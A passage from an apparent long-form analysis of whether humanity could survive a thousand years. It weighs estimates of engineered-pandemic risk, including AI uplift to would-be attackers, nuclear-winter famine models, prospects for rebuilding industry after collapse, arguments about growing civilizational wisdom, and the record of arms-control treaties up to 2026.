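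In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous harm but couldn't threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now put "world-changing destruction" plausibly within reach of smaller actors, at much lower cost. His model for defense is fire safety, on which Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year by 2014. They changed building materials, wrote fire codes and installed alarms instead of trying to make matches safe, and he thinks people could protect buildings against disease in the same way. Later generations could maintain such protections without being any wiser than the people who built them.

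The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubts that technology is moving toward anything like easy nuclear weapons, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Other critics object to the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discusses as a remedy. But a commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom says it would be necessary only if a single malicious use of some biological invention could kill billions. Bostrom also suggests much milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order. Background checks would lower *q*, and limits on who can make DNA would lower *N*.

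### Why biological attacks have been rare

Few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with disease. The best known is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which ran the most extensive biological weapons program yet discovered outside a government, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. In a database that Righetti uses, terrorists obtained a biological agent in only 26 of 130 recorded attempts, and none of the attempts started an epidemic.

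Most terrorists have little reason to want a biological weapon. They usually seek attention or political gains, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. An assessment in CTC Sentinel (2022), a journal on terrorism, concluded that Covid-19 had probably not changed the danger much. The pandemic might attract apocalyptic cults and some extremists to biological weapons, but it was more likely to discourage most other groups.

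Tacit skill, which people learn by practice rather than from instructions, is another barrier. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. The evidence that tacit skill matters comes largely from programs in the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have since become simpler.

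Lack of skill keeps *N* small, and lack of motive keeps *q* small. The skill barrier looks more likely to weaken over a thousand years, because people keep making useful methods easier. If it does, *q* may rise too. Righetti notes that people are less likely to start a project they expect to take a year with a 1% chance of success than one they expect to take three months with a 20% chance. Past terrorists may have lacked interest partly because the task was hard.

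The need for skill also doesn't protect against people who already have it. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in the same issue of CTC Sentinel that the most significant new risk comes from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Competent scientists with good motives can also have accidents. Sotos cites evidence that the flu pandemic that began in 1977 came from a strain preserved in a laboratory.

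### Recent estimates and the effect of AI

Righetti has made the most detailed public estimate of *N* and *q* for biological attacks. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five, and counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. He starts with about 150,000 people who have doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million other science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. He estimates that 89,000 of them could succeed, with a range of 23,000 to 405,000. He puts the chance that any of those 89,000 causes an epidemic at 0.15% a year, so *q* is about 1 in 60 million.

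He then supposes that AI gives an extra tenth of science graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helps attackers plan. *N* rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly risk rises about sevenfold, to 1.0%. The risk rises less than *N* because, by his estimates, the added people are less likely than trained biologists to attempt an attack. This requires no new biotechnology, so it could happen even if biology stopped advancing.

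Two surveys cover a wider range of events, including accidents. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports the views of 46 experts and 22 forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 77 people surveyed before and after a laboratory trial of AI assistance. The table gives median estimates.

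| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Yearly risk if AI helps much more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Attack by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Experts in the 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, before the trial results | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
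| Parry and colleagues, after the trial results | Same | 0.2% | not comparable |

In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. Of those with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, which is a modest reason to prefer the lower estimates of risk. But the trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

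Even a yearly risk of 0.2% would leave only about a 14% chance of going a thousand years without such an outbreak. But most of these outbreaks would kill far fewer than ten million people. Righetti's range for deaths implies that roughly one in twenty would kill at least that many. His figures give about a 93% chance of a thousand years without a catastrophe caused by such attackers, or about 60% if AI helps them as much as he supposes. These estimates exclude accidents and attacks by governments or larger groups.

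The odds are worse in the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, because it covered any engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of a thousand years without such a pathogen would be 59% on the superforecasters' median forecast and 26% on the experts'.

Forecasts varied widely around all these medians. Before the trial, the middle half of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. The world would have a 95% chance of going a thousand years without a large human-caused outbreak if the risk were 0.005% a year, but almost no chance if it were 1%.

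### What would settle the matter

Repeating the laboratory trial with newer AI models would show whether *N* is growing. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate roughly doubled, and it rose to 1.3% a year if half of novices succeeded. The forecasters evidently think that skill matters but that other barriers would remain.

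Testing defenses would also help. Governments could hire people to try to get past the safeguards at companies that sell DNA, and could measure how long it takes to detect an unfamiliar disease and deliver a vaccine. If these defenses improved faster than the skills spread, the risk could fall even as *N* grew.

Righetti expects *q* to be the hardest quantity to estimate, because public records miss plots that fail early or that the police don't disclose. Those records show about eight cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times the recorded rate. Intelligence agencies could check whether the record of attempts to spread disease is equally incomplete. If it is, and a forecaster used it to estimate a yearly risk of 0.01%, the true risk would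 be about 0.3%, and the chance of a thousand safe years would be 5% instead of 90%.

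## Whether a catastrophe would be the end

Humanity does not have to avoid every nuclear war to survive for a thousand years. At the median expert's rate of about 0.25% a year, a thousand years would bring 2.5 nuclear wars on average, assuming the risk returned to the same level after each one. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe altogether would be only 8%. If each war had a 1% chance of causing extinction, though, the total risk of extinction from nuclear war would be about 2.5%, so humanity would very probably still exist.

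The table shows humanity's chance of surviving nuclear war for a thousand years at three of the yearly rates discussed earlier.

| Chance that one war causes extinction | 0.05% a year (superforecasters) | 0.25% a year (experts) | 1% a year (Hellman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 50% | 78% | 29% | 0.7% |

At the experts' rate, the chance of extinction exceeds 50% only if each war has at least a 28% chance of causing it. That rate also includes wars far smaller than the full-scale war Hellman has in mind.

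Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a nuclear war would end humanity. Ord guesses that nuclear war poses a 1 in 1,000 existential risk over the next hundred years. Combined with the experts' rate, his guess implies that about 0.4% of nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. With the superforecasters' rate, the figure is 2%. *Extinction of the human species* points out why extinction is hard to bring about: a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live.

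Engineered pandemics may be a greater threat to humanity's survival than nuclear war. Ord's guess for the existential risk from them is more than thirty times his guess for nuclear war, so a low risk of extinction from nuclear war doesn't make humanity safe.

### Famine after a nuclear war

In a large nuclear war, nuclear winter would probably kill more people than the blasts. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would block sunlight for years and leave the land below cold and dark.

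In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would run out of food. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
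| 27 million tonnes | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the smallest war, the world's main crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest, farmland would cool by almost 15°C and crop calories would fall by about 90%.

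These numbers depend heavily on how people respond. The Rutgers team assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half the grain now fed to animals. If people shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the animal feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The team also left out hardier crops and foods that grow with little light, such as mushrooms.

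Other assumptions make the estimates too hopeful. The team assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could and give the rest nothing, but real governments would probably give some food to people who later starved anyway. The team also ignored shortages of fuel and fertilizer. Soot would damage the ozone layer too, but the direct harm to health from the extra ultraviolet light looks small compared with the famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

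Even the worst case is far from extinction. About a billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model, which uses the included countries' 2010 populations, would survive both the bombs and the famine. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries, though large numbers of refugees might arrive.

### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Rain usually washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. In the stratosphere, soot can last for years, partly because sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them higher. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometers. The famine estimates therefore depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere.

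Reisner and colleagues (2018), working at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modeled the fires from a hundred small warheads used by India and Pakistan in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They found that the fires would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but that the vast majority would stay below about 12 kilometers. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. But when they placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly in the upper part of the lower atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the fires. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the dispute to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

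A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inward, sends smoke much higher than a fire that spreads with the wind. British bombing started a firestorm in Hamburg in 1943, and its smoke rose an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers. The atomic bomb also caused a firestorm in Hiroshima, but the fire in Nagasaki burned only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because there was less to burn and hills shielded some buildings.

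Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated how the amount of fuel changes the effect on climate. With 10 kilograms of burned material per square meter, rain quickly removed the soot and the world did not cool. With 160 kilograms per square meter, a hundred simultaneous firestorms put soot in the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier models.

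Moisture can also raise a plume by several kilometers, because water vapor releases heat when it condenses. The Los Alamos fire simulations left this heat out, and critics reasonably think they underestimated how high the smoke would go. But water can wash soot out of the rising smoke, and scientists don't know how much it would remove.

Andrew Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that since the 1980s researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have doubted it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in a strategy that a nuclear winter would make suicidal. That interest is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. Wagman and his colleagues found that fires in dense fuel could cause cooling, even though they worked at Lawrence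 Livermore, a weapons laboratory.

Climate models can also give different results. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used a Canadian model to study the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. They found years of global cooling but also a brief warming of the land in the first northern summer. Alan Robock, a Rutgers climate scientist who has long warned of nuclear winter, reviewed the work and objected that the soot disappeared much sooner than in earlier models and that this was not explained.

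Congress requested an independent assessment, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee did no modeling of its own and declined to predict how bad a given war would be. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to the behavior of food markets. It also judged that earlier scenarios with tens of thousands of warheads were out of date, and proposed 2,000 for a large war, less than half the number in the Rutgers team's worst case. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had earlier estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would put about 30 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, a fifth of the amount in that worst case.

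How much soot would reach the stratosphere is disputed, and the answer greatly affects how many people would die. All the wars in the table would count as catastrophes regardless of soot, because each would kill more than ten million people directly. None would starve everyone, even if all the soot reached the stratosphere. Soot matters most to whether civilization would break down, because countries far from the fighting could keep it going if their harvests did not fail.

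### Whether survivors could rebuild

A small group can be enough to continue the species. Baum and colleagues report that estimates of the smallest human population that could last range from 150 to 40,000 people. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia. But survivors have to live close enough together to have children, so 40,000 people scattered among small bunkers might have worse prospects than 5,000 in one valley.

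Farming would probably return, if it stopped at all. Survivors would know that it works, and they would have books, as well as seeds and animals that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed. Some modern crops do badly without modern chemicals, but older varieties would yield far more than the plants the first farmers grew. Worn-out soil and a shortage of easily mined phosphorus, an important fertilizer, would make farming harder. Baum and colleagues put only a small probability on people losing agriculture and never redeveloping it. But if the first generations failed to restart farming, their descendants might have to wait thousands of years for a suitable climate.

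It is more doubtful that survivors would rebuild industry. Industry developed independently only once, in Britain, and then spread. The Romans and the Chinese had advanced farming and large trading networks for centuries without industrializing. Some historians think Britain could industrialize only because it had an unusual combination of expensive labor, cheap energy and scientific habits, which survivors might not have. Survivors might also blame industry for the disaster and reject it.

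People have already burned the cheapest coal and oil and mined the richest ores. The loss of ores may matter less, because much of the metal now sits in cities and landfills in a more usable form. Fuel is harder to replace. Rivers and wind could supply a good deal of power, but no society has industrialized without fossil fuels. For this reason, Baum and colleagues tentatively expect later civilizations to be smaller. They think that industry, if lost, is about as likely as not to ever return.

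Rodriguez and MacAskill are more optimistic. In a 2020 essay, Rodriguez considered increasingly severe disasters, up to one that killed 99.99% of people and left about 800,000. Even in that case, she thought extinction soon afterward was unlikely, partly because survivors could live on stored goods while they learned to farm. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thinks civilization would probably recover even if 99% of people died. He does worry that survivors might lack the fuel to rebuild, and considers this a reason to leave easily mined coal in the ground.

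Rodriguez mainly asked whether people would survive, and Baum and colleagues agree that they probably would. The disagreement is over whether industry would return. If it never did, humanity might live on for a very long time and still have lost most of its potential, which would be an existential catastrophe. A collapse could therefore be many times more likely to end industry for good than to cause extinction.

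### The next blow

Survivors would also face later dangers. Our ancestors provide some evidence of how serious those would be, since they were few and had no industry. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) sets the limit on natural extinction risk mentioned earlier. That limit covers all natural causes combined, including unknown ones, and is lower if the record of human survival is longer or less certainty is required.

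| Record of survival | Yearly risk of natural extinction | How firm the limit is | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | below 1 in 14,000 | almost certain | below 7% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | below 1 in 87,000 | likely | below 1.1% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | below 1 in 870,000 | likely | below 0.1% |

They also checked whether the record is misleading because only survivors can study it. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000, and a species typically needed a million years to develop science. Most species would die out first, and those that succeeded would have taken only about a thousand years. A species that has survived 200,000 years is therefore unlikely to have faced so high a risk. In their simplest model, this bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would be useless only if science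 took a nearly fixed time to appear, which they consider implausible.

These limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons. Even Ord's low guess for nuclear war, equivalent to 1 in 100,000 a year, is almost nine times the lowest limit in the table.

For survivors spread across several continents, the record is fairly reassuring. If rebuilding took five hundred years and the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, they would have a 0.6% chance of dying out first. But one epidemic, storm or feud could wipe out a single group on an island. If that group's risk of dying out were 0.1% a year, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within five hundred years. Survivors might also face a ruined climate or an engineered disease that was still spreading. Baum and colleagues note that tiny populations have lasted for many generations on remote islands,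 but doubt that such a population could survive for thousands of years.

Rebuilding brings a different danger, because people who recover industry can make nuclear weapons again. In a deliberately pessimistic example, the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25% whenever the world is armed, every war destroys industry, and rebuilding takes two hundred years. The world would average about 1.7 collapses in a thousand years, with a 59% chance of at least two. The chance of never losing industry for good would be 84% if it had a 90% chance of returning after each collapse, but 37% if it had only a 50% chance.

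Real wars would probably be less destructive than this, since many could kill ten million people yet leave industry intact in most countries. But each recovery would use up more of the remaining fuel, so a second recovery could be harder than the first.

### Learning how often collapse is final

We have no example of a society recovering from a global collapse, and we could learn little from even a few. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the chance a collapse is final is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. They would need to see 32 recoveries in a row to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. Better evidence has to come from studying the steps of recovery separately.

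The first is how modern cities burn, which scientists understand much less well than the climate, according to the National Academies. The Academies recommend mapping the fuel in cities, measuring the smoke from urban fires, and having different teams run their models on the same set of war scenarios. If typical targets turned out to hold far less than 160 kilograms of burnable material per square meter, the larger famine estimates would look much too high. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own study of the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

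Food production is easier to test. Governments could find out how quickly farmers can switch to crops that tolerate cold, and whether factories could produce enough food without sunlight before stored food ran out.

The return of industry is the hardest step to study, because industrialization has happened only once. Historians can investigate how close other societies came to industrializing, and geologists can measure how much coal survivors could reach with simple tools. Engineers could try to make steel, fertilizer and electrical equipment from scrap, charcoal and water power alone. If they succeeded using no more labor and materials than a farming society could spare, the main argument that collapse would be permanent would be much weaker.

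## Whether collective wisdom can grow and last

Pessimists from Carl Sagan to Toby Ord blame much of the danger on a lack of wisdom, so they should expect more wisdom to make civilization safer. The thousand-year question rules out that added safety by assuming wisdom doesn't grow. The amount of safety ruled out depends on what a wiser civilization would do differently, which few writers have explained in detail.

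### What a wise civilization would be like

Ord writes that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure* (2020), he compares humanity to an adolescent, old enough to get into serious trouble but not to think it through. A typical species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. On this scale, he says, a four-year election cycle is like the next four hours of a person's life, which would make a thousand years about six weeks.

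Ord thinks humanity needs "civilizational virtues" such as prudence and patience. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, defends the idea that a civilization can have virtues. He defines a civilizational virtue as a characteristic that a civilization develops over time and that is valuable either for its results or for its own sake. A group may have such a trait because most of its members do, or because of how its institutions work. For instance, individual scientists are often biased, yet the scientific community slowly corrects their mistakes. If Sandberg is right, a civilization could become wiser even if its members remained just as shortsighted.

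The condition "no gain in wisdom" therefore rules out lasting improvements in institutions as well as in people.

Sandberg also thinks virtuous behavior has to come from good reasons. A world at peace only because of mutually assured destruction would not have the virtue of peace, so the stability Waltz described would not count as wisdom. For the question of whether civilization will last, motives matter only if they affect how long the peace holds.

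A useful definition of wisdom has to describe conduct that we can observe before we know how things turn out. If wisdom meant whatever makes the world safer, "more wisdom would make us safe" would be true by definition, and we couldn't use it to predict anything. Foresight, restraint and coordination qualify because we can check whether governments prepare for dangers they have not yet met, give up weapons they could build, and keep agreements when relations are bad.

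### How much safety is enough

Ord calls the goal existential security, which means existential risk that is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an online essay that collects his remarks on the subject, separates two necessary tasks: getting out of immediate danger and building safeguards that keep later generations out of it. Ord considers zero risk impossible, so he proposes a strict "risk budget" for humanity's whole future, which each generation would use very carefully.

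In his example, people reduce existential risk to 1% a century. If it stayed there, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the previous century's, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

This difference matters enormously in the very long run but hardly at all over a thousand years. A constant risk of 1% a century gives a 90% chance of surviving ten centuries, and the falling risk gives 94%. So a civilization could fall well short of existential security and still probably last a thousand years.

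Ord thinks the risk could keep falling without a constant increase in effort, because work on institutions or on understanding the dangers also helps later centuries. He adds that new dangers may stop appearing if technology reaches a limit. A world that advanced only in small steps would get some of this benefit early, since new dangers would appear slowly, but it would still have to deal with the old ones.

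### Thorstad's criticism

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad says the argument from wisdom is "thin on details". He finds little in Sagan or Ord about what becoming wise means, why we should expect it, or how it would reduce the risk. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century, as prejudices receded and people got used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable but doubts that such familiar trends could make the world many times safer. He notes that Bostrom attributes the idea to an optimist, and that even this optimist doesn't claim the rise would be enough.

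Thorstad tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues, starting with unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to whoever was in charge. He considers this increase too small by orders of magnitude.

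The figure of twenty is too low for the countries that matter most. Only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The United States has about 4%, which makes its factor about 24, and Russia has less than 2%, which makes its factor nearly 60. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord made the same calculation for Britain, which has about 1% of the world's people, and concluded that it might underinvest in safety by a factor of 100.

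But caring twenty times as much about a risk doesn't make it twenty times smaller. In Aschenbrenner's illustration of safety spending, 1% more safety output lowers the risk by about 0.3%. At that rate, if a united world produced twenty times as much safety output, the risk would fall only about 2.5-fold, and a hundred times as much would cut it about fourfold. On this point the calculation is too generous to Ord.

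It also leaves out the most direct benefit of unity: countries that trust each other are less likely to fight. Thorstad treats unity as a reason to spend more on safety. That makes sense for asteroids or pandemics, but nuclear war requires hostile countries. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and fought each other for centuries, yet hardly anyone now worries about a nuclear war between them. Neither achieved this by spending heavily on protection from the other. If the United States, Russia and China came to trust each other as much, the risk of war between them could fall far more than twentyfold. The example is only modest evidence, since Britain and France became friends partly because they faced the same enemies.

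Thorstad's other test is patience. Citizens' assemblies and official commissioners can speak for future generations, and he accepts that such reforms have helped with climate change. But he doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are. Voters do accept some restraints of this kind, such as constitutions and independent central banks, but these require little sacrifice. Patience about catastrophic risk could require more. Sandberg gives the example of leaving fossil fuels in the ground for later generations, which might make people alive today worse off.

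### Why a thousand years is an easier test

Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, a claim that depends on humanity lasting for a very long time. He takes 20% a century as a pessimist's estimate of the present risk and asks how low the risk would have to go afterward. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, puts Thorstad's requirement at less than 1% a century, and Thorstad's own examples go down to 0.01%. The table shows what different reductions would achieve.

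| Risk per century | Reduction from 20% | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 11% | practically none |
| 6.7% | 3-fold | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20-fold | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 200-fold | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 2,000-fold | 99.9% | 99% |

A twentyfold reduction in risk, which Thorstad considers hopelessly small, would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. He is right that it would not secure the distant future. But his objection that the reduction is too small is much weaker over ten centuries, while his objection that nobody has explained how wisdom would produce it remains equally strong.

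Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's summary, suggests this could happen once a civilization has discovered nearly all possible technology. It could then build defenses against every known danger without worrying that a new invention would defeat them. He finds it hard to believe that such a world would face a lasting risk of 10% a century. That is a reason for hope about a very advanced civilization, but a world that advances in small steps might not reach that stage within a thousand years.

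Thorstad's 20% refers to existential catastrophe. The median expert puts the risk of a nuclear war that kills ten million people at 0.25% a year, or about 22% a century, so the reduction needed is almost the same. To have a 90% chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years, the world would have to cut the annual risk to 0.01%, a 25-fold reduction. For an even chance, a reduction of less than fourfold would be enough.

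The median expert in the 2024 survey of nuclear experts estimated that the six policies would halve the risk, which would raise the chance of a safe millennium from about 8% to 28%. A second set of policies that halved it again would raise the chance to 53%, a third to 73%, a fourth to 85% and a fifth to 92%. Nobody has a list of five such sets, and governments would probably adopt the easiest measures first. If a 25-fold reduction had to come entirely from more safety output, Aschenbrenner's illustrative figure implies that it would take about 46,000 times as much. A reduction on that scale is much easier to imagine if rivals stop being enemies than if they remain enemies and buy more safeguards.

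### What governments have managed so far

Governments have been making agreements about dangerous technology for more than sixty years. The table lists some of the most important.

| Agreement | In force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | since 1963 | Washington, Moscow and London moved their nuclear tests underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | Nine states now have nuclear weapons; North Korea left the treaty in 2003 |
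| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles; the United States later withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | since 1989 | Countries stopped making nearly all of the most harmful chemicals |
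| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired without a replacement |

The best evidence for restraint is the small number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because bomb material is hard to make and many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own weapons. The test ban achieved less. It spared people a great deal of radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

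The ban on biological weapons is the worst disappointment. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program. Anthrax leaked from one of its facilities in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, but Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors. Wiblin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the convention had just four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. They also mention that an earlier ban backfired, as Japan's biological weapons program began partly because its founders reasoned that anything Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially effective.

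Smallpox shows that even one government's record can be mixed. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate the disease and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Meanwhile, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official who later defected, Soviet scientists were preparing smallpox for use as a weapon. Most countries have since stopped routine vaccination, so few young people are now immune.

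The ozone agreement has a better record. When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But this agreement was easier to keep because manufacturers had affordable substitutes and no country gained a military advantage by cheating. Nuclear weapons have no such substitutes, and cheating on an arms treaty can bring a military advantage. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles collapsed even though inspectors had spent years verifying that the missiles were destroyed.

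Most of the successes came within a single generation, between the test ban of 1963 and the ozone and missile agreements of 1987. Some came later, including the chemical weapons ban of 1997, under which governments have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. But since 2002, the main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have ended one after another. If good agreements are a sign of wisdom, wisdom seems to have risen and then partly declined, which fits Ord's description of it growing "only falteringly, if at all".

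Ord finds more hope in how quickly moral opinion can change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that environmentalism became part of ordinary morality within a generation, and that nearly every English-speaking country had an environment minister within ten years of the movement's start. Koehler replied that climate change and factory farming had kept getting worse while more people cared about them. Ord granted that moral arguments don't always win, but pointed to Britain's falling use of coal. In *The Long Reflection* (2020), he sees a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries. Greater tolerance is a moral gain, but some of the most tolerant societies in history have built thousands of nuclear weapons.

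### After New START

The end of New START was a recent test of restraint. In February 2026, Lewis and Stein discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, reported no progress. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper there was no dialogue.

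Mamrov (2026) gives Moscow's version in *Гатилов*, a Russian state media report. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for a year if the United States did the same. Russia's envoy in Geneva, who has an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, accused Washington of being ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that by late September a Kremlin spokesman was saying talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long.

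In November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

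Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The principle has outlasted every treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, perhaps because leaders can repeat it without giving anything up. Those who believe it may still be less likely to start a war. But the principle does little to prevent an accident and does not limit the number of weapons.

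### Whether gains could last ten centuries

Thorstad accepts that institutions founded today to fight existential risk might last several centuries, but he doubts that they or their descendants would survive for millions of years. A thousand years lies between these periods, so the lifespans of past states and institutions are better evidence about survival over a thousand years than over the millions he considers.

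The evidence about states is discouraging. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues analyzed hundreds of premodern states using methods for studying death in living things. The risk that a state would end rose steeply during its first two centuries and then leveled off. They suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few as possible reasons. If these findings apply to modern states, a state that has lasted two hundred years is in more danger than a new one, and its age is not evidence that it has learned to survive.

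Luke Kemp, who worked on that study, develops the point about inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that societies built on domination become fragile as their elites take more of the wealth. He thinks many ordinary people did well after past collapses, but that a collapse today would be far worse because nuclear weapons exist and people depend on global supplies. He proposes sharing power more widely, for example through citizens' assemblies, rather than looking for wiser rulers.

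The collapse of states is also dangerous. If nuclear states lasted 300 years on average, and new states took over their weapons, nine of them would go through about thirty collapses in a thousand years. Even if only 2% of those collapses led to a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole thousand years would be about 55%. So far only one nuclear state has collapsed, the Soviet Union in 1991, which left nuclear weapons in Russia and three other countries. Those three had sent theirs to Russia by the end of 1996. This was a considerable success, but it depended on cooperation between Russia and the United States that would be hard to find now.

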